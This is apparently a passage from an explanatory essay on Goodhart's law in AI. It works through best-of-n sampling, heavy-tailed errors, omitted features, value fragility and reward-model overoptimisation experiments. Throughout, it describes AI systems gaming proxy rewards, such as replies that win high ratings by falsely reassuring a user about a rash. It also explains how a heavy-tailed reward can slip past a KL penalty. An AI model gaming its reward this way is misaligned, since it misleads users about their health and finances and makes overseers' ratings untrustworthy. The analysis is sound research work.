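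Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. A firm selling bad investments might learn how the company chooses between versions and fill the web with pages that lead the assistant to recommend schemes that go wrong only after the first week. The company can also create the problem itself if it pays staff a bonus for high ratings and they respond by sending the survey only to users who said thank you. Manheim and Garrabrant call failures caused by incentives "cobra effects", after a possibly untrue story that the British in India paid a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Much of Goodhart's own explanation of the monetary case was of this adversarial kind.

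*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the four don't imply that every proxy becomes harmful, or that optimising harder always makes the target worse. Two examples with the same selection method but different errors show how far the outcomes can differ.

### A case where more selection still helps

Suppose the assistant drafts 100 replies to each user, a program predicts the rating each reply would get, and the company sends the one with the highest predicted rating. Developers use this method and call it best-of-n sampling.

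Let V be how much good a reply would do and E the error in its score, so the score is M = V + E. Suppose V and E are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

V and E contribute to a reply's score M in the same way, so given the score they have the same expected value. Since they add up to M, each is M/2 on average. A reply that scores 3 therefore has an expected true value of 1.5.

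The highest of 100 draws from a standard bell curve averages 2.51. The variances of V and E add up to 2, so M has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, and the top score averages 2.51 × 1.41 ≈ 3.55. The true value of the chosen reply averages half of that, about 1.8. If the company could select by V itself, it would get 2.5. *Common Selection Scenarios* gives a shortcut for such calculations, which is to multiply the expected highest value by the correlation between measure and target. The correlation here is 0.71, and 2.51 × 0.71 ≈ 1.8.

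The chosen reply looks about twice as good as it is. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value. Compared with selecting by V, the company loses about 0.5 points with 10 drafts, 0.7 with 100 and 0.9 with 1,000. But the true value of the chosen reply keeps rising, from 1.1 to 1.8 to 2.3, so the only reason to stop is the cost of writing more drafts.

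### A case where it does harm

Now suppose the score has no random error, but one reply in 100 is an exploit. Every reply has an ordinary quality Z, which follows a standard bell curve. For the other 99 replies, the score and the true value both equal Z. An exploit has a score of Z + 10 but a true value of Z − 5. It might be a very warm reply telling someone with a rash that there is nothing to worry about.

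| Number of drafts | Chance that they include an exploit | Average score of the chosen reply | Average true value of the chosen reply | Average true value in the milder case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 10 | 10% | 2.4 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 63% | 7.4 | −2.1 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 11.5 | −3.5 | 2.3 |

A single draft is an exploit one time in 100, which costs 5 points, so its average true value is −0.05.

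With 10 drafts, there is a 90.4% chance (0.99<sup>10</sup>) that none is an exploit. The company then gets the best of ten ordinary replies, worth 1.54 on average, which contributes 0.904 × 1.54 ≈ 1.39. In the other 9.6% of cases, an exploit is selected because of its ten-point advantage. It is worth about −5, which subtracts 0.48 and brings the overall average to about 0.9.

With 100 drafts, the chance that none is an exploit falls to 36.6%. The best of 100 ordinary replies is worth 2.51 on average, so these cases add only 0.92 to the expected value. In the other 63.4% of cases, the company sends an exploit worth about −4.7 on average, which subtracts 2.99. The expected value is therefore about −2.1.

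The true value rises and then falls because adding drafts improves the best ordinary reply only slowly but quickly raises the chance of an exploit. Going from 10 ordinary drafts to 100 improves the best one by about one point. It also makes an exploit more than six times as likely to appear, and sending an exploit instead of the best ordinary reply lowers the true value by about seven points. The average true value peaks at about 0.93 with 8 drafts and is lowest, at about −3.9, with around 370. After that it rises slowly, because there are usually several exploits and the company sends the best of them. The score rises throughout, so the company would see only improvement.

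The company could easily miss the problem in a test. If it examined 50 replies at random, there would be a 61% chance that none was an exploit, and score and true value would then agree perfectly in the sample.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) makes the same point with three possible outputs. Two of them each come up 49% of the time and the third 2% of the time. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The correlation between reward and acceptability is about 0.88, which most researchers would consider good. But a system that always produced the output with the highest reward would produce the least acceptable one every time, and average acceptability would fall from 0.743 to 0.4.

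### How many drafts are too many?

An exploit with a ten-point head start is an extreme case, but selection can also turn harmful if the bad options merely vary more than the good ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study questions with right and wrong answers and treat best-of-n sampling as a race between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose the scores of both groups follow bell curves, with averages μ<sub>c</sub> for correct answers and μ<sub>w</sub> for wrong ones, and standard deviations σ<sub>c</sub> and σ<sub>w</sub>. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, a few drafts help and very many do harm. Yano and colleagues estimate that the wrong answers catch up at around

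n = exp[(μ<sub>c</sub> − μ<sub>w</sub>)² / 2(σ<sub>w</sub> − σ<sub>c</sub>)²].

Suppose correct answers score one point higher on average than wrong ones and have a standard deviation of 1. Wrong answers catch up at about 7 drafts if their standard deviation is 1.5, but at about 3,000 if it is 1.25. The formula is only a rough guide, but it shows that a small difference in spread can greatly shift the turning point.

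Both Yano and colleagues and Khalaf and colleagues describe four possible patterns as selection gets stronger: steady improvement, steady decline, a rise followed by a fall, and a fall followed by a rise. Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that a bounded true reward can change direction at most once, and they use it in a method for finding the best number of drafts. But the exploit example changes direction twice, at 8 drafts and at about 370, and it would still do so if the quality of replies were bounded. So the theorem seems to need a further condition. For best-of-n sampling, it would be enough that true value changes direction at most once as the score goes up. The exploit example doesn't meet this condition, because true value rises through the ordinary replies, drops at the exploits and then rises again.

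### Light and heavy tails

Whether strong selection helps depends largely on how common extreme errors are. A distribution has light tails if extreme values become rare very quickly, as with people's heights, and heavy tails if they stay fairly common, as with wealth, where many people have ten times as much as the average person. Formally, a tail is heavy if it shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve.

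Suppose a reply scores 10. If V and E both follow standard bell curves, then V = 5 and E = 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as V = 0 and E = 10, so the reply is probably very good. Suppose instead that E has a heavy tail, with the probability of large errors falling only in proportion to 1/E<sup>4</sup>. Then V = 0 and E = 10 is about 17,000 times as likely as V = 5 and E = 5, and the high score is almost certainly due to error.

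Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of both results. They assume that V and E are independent and consider the options that score above a threshold, as that threshold rises without limit. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and V has no upper bound, the expected true value of these options also rises without limit. If the error has a heavy tail and V has a sufficiently lighter one, their expected true value returns to the average for all options. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", though on average it is no worse than picking at random.

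Heavy tails also weaken a common safeguard. When developers train a language model on a reward, they usually penalise it for moving away from the original model, as measured by KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues show that if the reward has a heavy tail, a model can earn an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no penalty. For instance, it could raise its average by one point by giving a reply with a reward of a million once in every million conversations. Such replies were not extremely rare in the original model, so making them slightly more common adds little to the KL divergence.

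El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied a goal bounded between 0 and 1, measured with heavy-tailed error. As selection gets stronger, the average value of the goal among the selected options first rises, then falls back to the average for all options. They offer a rough rule for how selective one can safely be in such cases. With a correlation of 0.99 between measure and goal, the limit is selecting the top 14% of options, and selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. They also prove that selection can be infinitely harmful even when the error averages zero at every level of the goal. In their example, worse options have heavier-tailed errors, so the highest scores increasingly go to very bad options that were greatly overrated.

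### Strong, weak and benign

Real errors are seldom independent of the target. If users who get bad medical advice feel relieved, the rating is most wrong exactly where the harm is greatest. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, therefore drop the assumption of independence. They sort cases by what happens to the goal as the threshold for the measure rises towards its limit:

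- There is no Goodhart effect if the measure stays correlated with the goal among the selected options, and the goal approaches its maximum.
- The effect is benign if that correlation fades to zero but the goal still approaches its maximum.
- It is weak if the expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum.
- It is strong if the goal falls to its minimum.

The milder of the two examples is benign because replies that score above 5 are still worth more on average than replies that score above 4. Nearly all the replies above 5 score only just above 5, so the small differences between their scores are mostly noise. A company that checked only whether scores still predicted quality among its top-scoring replies might wrongly conclude that selection had stopped working.

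Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the effect remains benign when V and E depend on each other, provided they follow a joint bell curve and V varies more than E. Without the second condition, selection can lower true value. If E had twice the standard deviation of V and a correlation of −0.75 with it, each extra point of score would go with an average loss of a quarter of a point in true value, but the measure would then be negatively correlated with the target even before selection. For joint bell curves in general, selection keeps helping as long as measure and target are positively correlated.

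They also give an example of the strong effect, in which the goal can't be negative and has a light tail, while the error has a heavy tail and tends to be large when the goal is small. The highest scores then go to options whose goal value is near zero. The goal falls faster in this example if the error's tail is somewhat lighter, so heavier tails aren't always worse when the error depends on the goal.

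These categories describe what happens as the number of options grows without limit, so they can mislead about selection on a realistic scale. In the exploit example, ordinary quality has no upper bound, so a company with enough drafts would eventually find exploits so well made that they benefited users. Under Majka and El-Mhamdi's definitions, there is therefore no Goodhart effect. But the average true value would be negative for any number of drafts between about 35 and about 200 million.

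### Which conditions make a proxy safe?

A proxy is safe under any amount of selection if it is positively correlated with the target and the two follow a joint bell curve. It is also safe if its errors have very light tails and are independent of the target. If neither condition holds, it may still be safe under weak selection. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a result of this kind, called "Goldilocks' Law". However little information designers give an agent about what they want, some proxy will make the agent useful if its capabilities are limited enough. According to the paper, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises its expected proxy reward will cause a catastrophe unless the designers specify an astronomical amount of information. In the exploit example, choosing among 8 drafts is safe in this sense, but choosing among 100 is not.

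Other conditions sound reassuring but aren't enough. The correlation was 0.88 in the example with three outputs, where choosing the highest reward meant choosing the worst output. Errors that average zero aren't enough either, even if their tails are light. Kwa and colleagues describe a case where the score is exact for very good and very bad options, but has a large random error for middling ones, those with a true value between −1 and 1. Extreme scores then come almost entirely from middling options that were lucky. However strong the selection, their expected true value never exceeds 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0. It should be 1, because the better middling options need less luck to reach a high score, but either way the gain is limited.)

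Capping the score at 5 offers some protection, but less than the company might expect. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart in their sense, because the score can't grow without limit. But a bound can cause trouble if the true stakes are heavy-tailed, as when a trading program gets the same reward for a ruinous loss as for a large one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang explain why the error can still be enormous. If the score is bounded but the true value can fall very low, the score's worst overestimates are the worst outcomes. For example, an ordinary rating of 5 has a huge error if the advice later kills the user who gave it.

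A measure can also go wrong because the system changes the people it serves. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation algorithm whose users come to prefer whatever they are shown. The measure used to choose between settings of the algorithm underestimated how quickly this happens, but its scores still had a correlation of 0.8 with the users' true satisfaction. Out of 100,000 settings, the best was worth 56,539 on the simulation's scale, while the one with the highest score was worth only 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't claim that this toy model proves anything about real systems.

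Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, draw a much more pessimistic conclusion from the mathematics. They argue that errors are unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a good outcome, that strong Goodhart effects are plausibly the default for general-purpose AI, and that nobody can find the breaking point in advance. They conclude that there must be a principled limit on how far developers optimise such systems. The theorems show what follows from each kind of error, but which kind real systems have is an empirical question, so the theorems don't establish that strong Goodhart effects are the default. The claim about the breaking point is still a serious one, because knowing that a safe number of drafts exists is little help to a developer who can't tell whether it is 8 or 8,000.

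### When nobody can sample the errors

The arithmetic doesn't depend on whether V is a value, let alone an irreducible one. A plant breeder who picks the best of 100 lines of wheat by the yield of one small plot faces the same problem as the company. If chance differences between plots are as large as the real differences between lines, the chosen line will be about half as far above average as it looked.

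But the breeder can grow the winning line in twenty more plots the next year. After doing this with many lines, she will have a record of how large the errors from single plots usually are and how often they are very large. The company can't keep such a record, because the error is M minus V, and Majka and El-Mhamdi acknowledge that people in real settings have access to neither the goal nor the error. If the company used its panel's verdicts in place of V, it would miss any error that the panel shares with the users, such as being fooled by warm reassurance.

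To learn about errors from scores alone, Kwa and colleagues had an open reward model score 16,000 responses from a language model. The scores roughly followed a bell curve, which the researchers take as a strong sign that the errors have light tails too. This doesn't show that the errors are independent of true quality, and Kwa and colleagues suspect they aren't, because others had already measured a fall in quality when optimising against similar reward models.

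Yano and colleagues propose a rule for when to stop sampling, which also needs only the scores. They fit two overlapping bell curves to the scores and assume that the curve with the higher average belongs to the correct answers. That may be reasonable for mathematics problems, where they can check the assumption against known answers. In the exploit example, the rule would treat the exploits as the correct answers.

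The company can do better where some outcomes are beyond serious dispute, as with an untreated illness. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends testing a proxy under the same selection it will be used to guide. If one reply in 100 were an exploit, the company would have to check about 300 random replies to have a 95% chance of seeing one, and if one in 10,000 were, it would have to check about 30,000. But if it checked only winning replies, each chosen from 1,000 drafts, the first one would almost certainly be an exploit at the one-in-100 rate. A doctor could read the winning replies about rashes and recognise false reassurance. The company could also read the winning reply about the letter to the brother, but its readers might not agree on whether it was an exploit or very good advice.

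## Fifth test: what happens to the things the measure leaves out?

Suppose the company's rating recorded exactly how satisfied each user was after a week. The rating would still leave out whether users were healthy, able to pay their bills, or on speaking terms with their families. If the company then raised the rating as far as it could, those things might stay the same, or they might get much worse.

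### A model with missing features

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied this problem with a model of a person who gives a robot an incomplete goal:

- A state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature that the person cares about. Each feature has a lowest possible level.
- The true value function gives how good each state is. It rises whenever one feature rises and the others stay the same.
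- Resources are limited. Each state has a cost, which also rises with every feature, and the robot can reach only states whose cost is within a fixed limit.
- The proxy rises with each feature it includes, but it includes only some of them.

Value, proxy and cost all change without sudden jumps. The robot raises the proxy as far as the limit allows, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if it settles on a final state, every omitted feature is then at its lowest possible level. Suppose the proxy includes happiness but omits beauty. The proof goes like this:

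1. Suppose the proxy is as high as it can go, but beauty is still above its minimum.
2. Lower beauty a little. The proxy stays the same, because it doesn't depend on beauty.
3. The cost falls, because it depends on every feature. Some resources are now spare.
4. Spend them on happiness. Because cost has no sudden jumps, a small enough increase stays within the limit.
5. The proxy is now higher than it was in step 1. But it was supposed to be as high as possible already, so beauty can't have been above its minimum.

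The robot doesn't need to have anything against beauty. It is enough that beauty uses resources that could go to happiness.

Step 3 assumes that lowering an omitted feature always frees something for the included ones, which is often true but not always. If the assistant has 200 words and uses 30 to tell a user to see a doctor, it has 30 fewer for sympathy. But a factory owner who measures only output can't maximise it by keeping workers awake all night, because exhausted workers make less. Maximising output therefore protects their sleep, up to the point where more sleep would stop raising output. So the theorem applies to features that compete with the measure, and a feature that helps to raise the measure has some protection.

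Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a website that recommends content, whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the site optimises the proxy, the total can rise to 20, when all four are at 5. But if no feature can fall below zero, the total ends at about 14.1, with no diversity or well-being left. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that true value eventually fell whichever two features they put in the proxy.

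### Happiness and beauty

The philosopher Sven Neth uses a smaller example in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026). The world has only two features, happiness x and beauty y, and neither can fall below zero. The true value is x + y. The limit is 2<sup>x</sup> + 2<sup>y</sup> ≤ 20, so each extra unit of a feature uses up twice as much of the limit as the one before.

The best state has equal amounts of happiness and beauty. Then 2<sup>x</sup> = 10, so x and y are each about 3.32 and the total is about 6.64. Suppose nobody can measure beauty, so an optimiser maximises happiness alone. By the theorem, beauty ends at 0, where it still uses up 2<sup>0</sup> = 1 of the 20. That leaves 2<sup>x</sup> = 19, so happiness and the total are both about 4.25.

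If the world starts at (3, 3), which costs only 16, it might go through these states:

| Happiness | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first the optimiser can raise happiness by using spare resources, and the world gets better. Once those run out, each further gain in happiness requires a larger loss of beauty. The last quarter-unit of happiness lowers beauty by two units, so most of the damage comes at the end.

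If the world starts at (2, 2) instead, its value rises from 4 to 4.25 even though it loses all its beauty. Leaving a feature out can even be harmless. In another of Neth's examples, x + y can't exceed 5, the true value is x + 2y, and the proxy is y alone. Maximising y leads to (0, 5), which is worth 10, the highest value possible.

### When does leaving something out do harm?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell answer with a condition called compactness. For any level of value, the set of states that the available resources allow and that are worth at least that much must include its own boundary and not go on forever in any direction. This ignores, for now, that features have lowest possible levels. Roughly, if someone pushes the world far enough in any direction, it becomes either bad or impossible with the available resources.

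They prove that this condition holds exactly when optimising any incomplete proxy would make things arbitrarily bad, provided an omitted feature can fall far enough. In the example of happiness and beauty, suppose beauty could fall to −100 instead of stopping at 0. An optimiser would lower it that far to gain another 0.07 units of happiness, and the true value would end at about −96.

Neth thinks this condition is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because the harm depends on how far the omitted features can fall. The example satisfies compactness, yet a world that starts at (2, 2) improves, because beauty can't go below 0. A peer reviewer of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (NeurIPS 2020), the conference version of the paper, described the result similarly, writing that an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly if it can reach an arbitrarily bad region.

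The condition is too strong because it excludes any value function with a lower bound. If no state can be worth less than 0, then every feasible state is worth at least 0, and without lowest levels the set of those states is unbounded. But a proxy can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e<sup>−(x+y)</sup>), which always lies between 0 and 1 and ranks states in the same order. Maximising happiness still takes the world from (3, 3) to a worse state, although compactness no longer holds.

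Neth proposes two other conditions:

- **Minimal Balance:** in every best reachable state, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum.
- **Actual Balance:** at least one omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every reachable state where that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present one.

Given the theorem, Minimal Balance implies that maximising the proxy never leads to a best state, and Actual Balance implies that it leads to a state worse than the present one. No state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, so Actual Balance holds for a world that starts at (3, 3) but not for one that starts at (2, 2). Minimal Balance holds for both. Maximising happiness leads to a state worth about 2.4 less than the best one, so by Neth's reckoning it would be worth giving up as much as that to find and maximise the true value instead.

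To defend Minimal Balance, Neth compares features to people bargaining over fixed resources. A good settlement would give something to at least some of the people who took no part in the bargaining. But in the example where the true value was x + 2y, the best settlement gave nothing to x, so the condition has to be checked for the features in question. Actual Balance says that losing the feature would leave the world worse than it is now. People can often judge this without knowing the whole value function, which is an advantage in practice, even if the condition might seem to assume what it is meant to prove. For example, a university department that counts publications can ask whether any number of insignificant papers would make up for losing all the significance of its work, and Neth thinks none would.

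The theorem is about the end result of full optimisation, and Neth acknowledges that it doesn't show how quickly the harm arrives. Showing that would require further assumptions about the path the optimiser takes.

### Including everything at the wrong weights

A proxy can include every feature and still go wrong by trading them off at the wrong rates. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, call this a tradeoff proxy. Maximising such a proxy always leads to a state where nobody could raise one feature without lowering another. But Cross and colleagues prove that if the possible levels of the features are bounded, some tradeoff proxy leads to the worst of these states. In their example, an agent running a restaurant has been trained to care about both the number of meals it serves and customer satisfaction. Its value function could rise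 with both and still be highest where the agent gives up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

How wrong do the weights have to be? In Neth's example, suppose the proxy is happiness plus some fraction of beauty:

| Weight on beauty | Happiness | Beauty | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 1/2 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 1/10 | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
| 1/19 or less | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

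Giving beauty half its proper weight loses less than 3% of the value. Giving it a tenth loses about a quarter, and giving it less than a nineteenth has the same effect as leaving it out. The loss from a moderate error is small partly because each extra unit of a feature takes more resources than the last, which favours a mixture of the two features.

### One wrong state

Cross and colleagues also consider errors about particular states. In their simplest model, people give each of finitely many states a value from 0, the worst imaginable, to 1, the best. The agent's value function may differ from theirs in at most a fraction β of the states. Cross and colleagues call the outcome catastrophic if the expected human value falls to that of the worst state as the agent's power to optimise grows without limit, whatever method of optimisation the agent uses.

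For example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. Turning one train slows it down, and turning both makes them crash:

| What the trains do | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent's values are right in three states out of four, but an agent that fully optimised for them would crash the trains.

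This works for any human value function that gives no state a perfect 1 and doesn't value all states equally. If there are N states, a catastrophic proxy exists exactly when β is at least 1/N, meaning the test allows at least one wrong state. One such proxy matches the human values in every state except the worst, which it gives a 1.

If people do give some states a 1, a proxy has to be wrong about more states to be catastrophic. If there are P of these perfect states and people use at least three different values, a catastrophic proxy exists exactly when β is at least (P + 1)/N. The proxy has to underrate every perfect state as well as overrate the worst one, because otherwise an optimiser might choose a perfect state. At the junction, if people valued both trains going straight at 1.0 instead of 0.9, an agent that was wrong only about the crash would value the two outcomes equally, and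 what happened would depend on how it broke the tie.

Cross and colleagues prove a similar result for states that vary continuously. Some catastrophic proxy passes the test, however small an error the test allows and however rarely it allows a larger one. This proxy matches human values almost everywhere but has a thin spike at the worst state.

Cross and colleagues point out that these theorems show that such proxies exist, not that training would find them. They call the spike unnatural and expect the most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned with people. To estimate the probability of a catastrophe, they would need to know which wrong value functions training tends to produce.

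In the railway example, suppose the agent is wrong about one of the four states, chosen at random, and gives it a random value between 0 and 1. The trains crash only if that state is the crash and its value is above 0.9, which has a probability of 1/4 × 1/10, or 1 in 40. But a railway with 20 switches has 1,048,576 settings. If the agent gives random values to 1% of them, about 1,000 of those will have values above 0.9. If the best setting is really worth 0.9, the agent will choose one of those 1,000 instead, whatever that setting is really worth.

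So a low error rate gives little assurance if the errors are random and the agent searches every setting. But errors from training needn't be random. An agent could be wrong about the delay in all of those settings and still never prefer a crash.

### Unhackable rewards

A designer might hope to simplify the true reward in a way that could never do harm. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected score can never lower the expected true reward. They compare policies, which are rules for what an agent does in each situation, including policies that choose at random with set probabilities. Over all such policies, they prove that a proxy and a true reward can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. (This leaves aside proxies that rank every policy just as the true reward does.)

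A proxy is hackable even if it ignores only a small difference between two good outcomes. Suppose an assistant can send a useless reply worth 0, a good one worth 9 or a slightly better one worth 10, and the proxy gives both good replies 10. A version that sends the best reply 95% of the time and the useless one 5% of the time averages 9.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. Switching to a version that always sends the reply worth 9 raises the proxy score to 10 but lowers the true reward to 9.

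This couldn't happen if the company considered only versions that always send the same reply, because the only way to raise the proxy would be to switch from the useless reply to a good one. Skalse and colleagues prove that non-trivial unhackable pairs always exist for policies without randomness, and for any finite set of policies.

Their standard is very strict, since it counts a drop from 9.5 to 9 as a failure even if the company's current assistant is worth only 6. Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). According to *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), that definition requires the proxy to be correlated with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the reference policy. If the current assistant is the reference,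 both new versions pass. This is close to the question behind Actual Balance, whether optimisation leaves people worse off than they are now.

### Is value fragile?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on AI risk, made a much broader claim in his 2009 post *Value is Fragile*. According to *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, he argued that a future not shaped by values reliably inherited from humans would contain almost nothing of worth. Most of his examples leave out one thing people value. A powerful AI whose values left out boredom might replay one excellent experience forever, and one whose values left out consciousness might fill the universe with flourishing that nobody feels.

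The theorem about omitted features helps show how one omission could be taken to an extreme, but it doesn't show that everything else would lose its value too. In Neth's example the features add up, so a world without beauty still has the value of its happiness. If the true value were happiness *times* beauty, the same world would be worth nothing. Yudkowsky's example of consciousness is persuasive because consciousness seems to work more like a multiplier, since a friendship that nobody experiences may be worth nothing. It is harder to believe that everything people value works this way.

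The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines the claim in his essay *An Even Deeper Atheism*. He cites Katja Grace's point that Yudkowsky's examples are all quite specific ways for values to be "slightly different". Leaving out consciousness entirely is not a small mistake. Yudkowsky has also suggested that if someone began randomly altering an exact specification of worthwhile happiness, its value would fall rapidly. Examples of leaving something out don't establish this, and halving one weight did little harm in the simple case of happiness and beauty.

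The best general argument Carlsmith has found is based on extremal Goodhart. He puts it roughly like this:

1. A slightly wrong value function is correlated with the right one over a limited range of options.
2. Extreme optimisation searches a much larger range.
3. In that range the correlation breaks down, so a very high score on the wrong function is no evidence of true value.
4. The result should therefore be about as good as a random option, and a random arrangement of matter is worth almost nothing.

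Carlsmith doesn't think this argument is conclusive, because someone still has to explain when and why the correlation breaks down. The argument applies well to the large railway with random errors, but not to a tradeoff proxy with slightly wrong weights, because that proxy still rises with everything people care about.

The argument also puts no limit on how small a difference in values can be disastrous, so Carlsmith applies it to people. Some of his friends would be content with a universe of repeated bliss, or with wonderful experiences that had no contact with reality. By Yudkowsky's standards, those futures would have lost nearly all their value. If every small difference matters this much, nobody should trust anyone else to optimise the future, or even trust themselves to do it after reading a book that changed them a little.

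Carlsmith thinks many people would do much better than that. If he is right, either small differences in values are less dangerous than the argument implies, or people's values would converge if they reflected on them. He points out that nobody has defended convergence as an empirical claim. The two explanations would have different implications for AI systems.

In the thread *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, readers of Carlsmith's essay argued about whether the problem arises in ordinary life. One doubted that adding powerful beings with different values always makes us worse off, because then ordinary population growth would be bad for us. Another replied that Carlsmith was discussing what someone would do with complete control of the universe. In everyday life, people care about each other somewhat and share important concerns, such as keeping oxygen in the atmosphere.

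Part of the disagreement comes from an ambiguity that *Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law* points out. "Optimising the wrong goal is dangerous" could mean that each wrong goal becomes dangerous at some level of optimisation, which may differ between goals, or that a single level makes every wrong goal dangerous. In the same way, every bridge may have a weight that would break it, even if some bridges can carry a ten-tonne lorry. If only the first claim is true, a better proxy may be safe at a level of optimisation that would make a worse one dangerous.

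It is also unclear how much simple models can show about the most extreme outcomes. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, consider the hypothesis that virtually any goal would lead to human extinction if pursued to the extreme. They take no position on whether it is true, but list conditions that a model must meet to be informative about a common argument for it. The model can't treat concepts such as happiness as basic, because the argument relies on how hard they are to specify in physical terms. It must also include an agent that can alter or dismantle almost anything around it. Neth's example meets neither condition, since it takes happiness as given and has no agent inside the world. It explains how optimising one feature can destroy another, but it is very weak evidence about extinction. Kovarik and colleagues worry that a model meeting all their conditions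 might be too complicated to analyse.

### What if there is no true value function?

All these models compare a proxy with a true value function. Reducing Goodhart, a series of forum posts quoted in the same thread, objects that people don't have one. It argues that anyone who infers a person's values has to decide, for example, what to do when the person says different things at different times, and that different decisions lead to different values. If this is right, it may be a mistake to ask how far a proxy diverges from the true function.

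Neth's conditions avoid part of this objection because they need much less than a unique set of numbers. Rescaling the values can make Compactness fail, even when the new scale keeps all the states in the same order. Actual Balance needs only a ranking, which needn't cover every pair of states, because it depends only on whether certain states are worse than the present one. Minimal Balance needs still less, because it depends only on which states are best. Someone who thinks it is meaningless to call one life 1.7 times as good as another can still accept either condition.

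But a person's values might not determine a ranking either, because there may be several reasonable interpretations of them that give different rankings. If Actual Balance holds on every interpretation, full optimisation makes things worse on all of them, and nobody has to choose between them. This is probably true of the woman with the rash, since an untreated serious illness is worse than her present life on any sensible interpretation of her values. The man who wanted to write to his brother is a harder case. His deepest wish is to make peace on one interpretation and to be left alone on another, so there may be no fact about whether an assistant that talked him out of writing served his values.

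So the objection doesn't make proxies safe. Optimisation can still do harm where the interpretations agree, and if they disagree, the company also has to decide what would count as harm.

### What the one-week rating leaves out

The rating isn't itself one of the things that make users better off, unlike the happiness in a proxy that includes happiness and omits beauty. Neth points out that the theorem still applies to proxies like the rating. The proof requires the proxy to rise with its own features, but those features needn't be worth anything. Everything that makes a user better off is therefore a feature the rating omits, unless the company adds it.

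We next need to know which of these things compete with the rating. If the assistant suggests a tactless letter and the brother sends a furious reply the next day, the user will probably give a low rating. Training therefore gives some protection against quarrels that break out within a week, but much less against an illness that shows after six months or an investment that fails after a year. If a warning about a rash makes users anxious and lowers their ratings, training for the highest possible rating will tend to remove the warning.

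The company can use Actual Balance to decide which omissions to worry about most. For each one, it can ask whether any amount of satisfaction would make up for the worst loss the assistant could cause. Hardly anyone would say yes about health, but people might well accept never learning to write their own letters if the assistant always wrote good ones for them. In practice, training stops well short of the highest possible rating, so the company has to examine the trained assistant to find out how much users have actually lost.

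## Checking for divergence in trained AI systems

The company could look for a gap between ratings and benefit by training the assistant on its ratings and scoring it by some better standard along the way. Researchers have run many experiments like this, and most follow the same steps:

1. Choose a proxy, and a better standard to compare it with.
2. Train a system to score highly on the proxy, without letting the better standard influence the training.
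3. Save copies of the system at intervals, and score each copy both ways.
4. Plot the two scores against the amount of training.

If both curves keep rising, the proxy still works. If the score on the better measure levels off while the proxy score climbs, further training is a waste of effort. If the score on the better measure falls, training has gone too far, which researchers call overoptimisation. A system past its peak can still be better than it was before training, so it also matters how its score compares with the starting score.

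### A reward model in place of people

The best-known experiment of this kind is OpenAI's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). It studied reward models, which are programs that predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Developers use these predictions as a reward because asking a person about every answer would be too expensive. Collecting enough human judgements to plot a reliable curve was also too expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of human judges.

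This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90% of these comparisons to train the proxies, which were smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, either by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model itself to increase its reward. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell.

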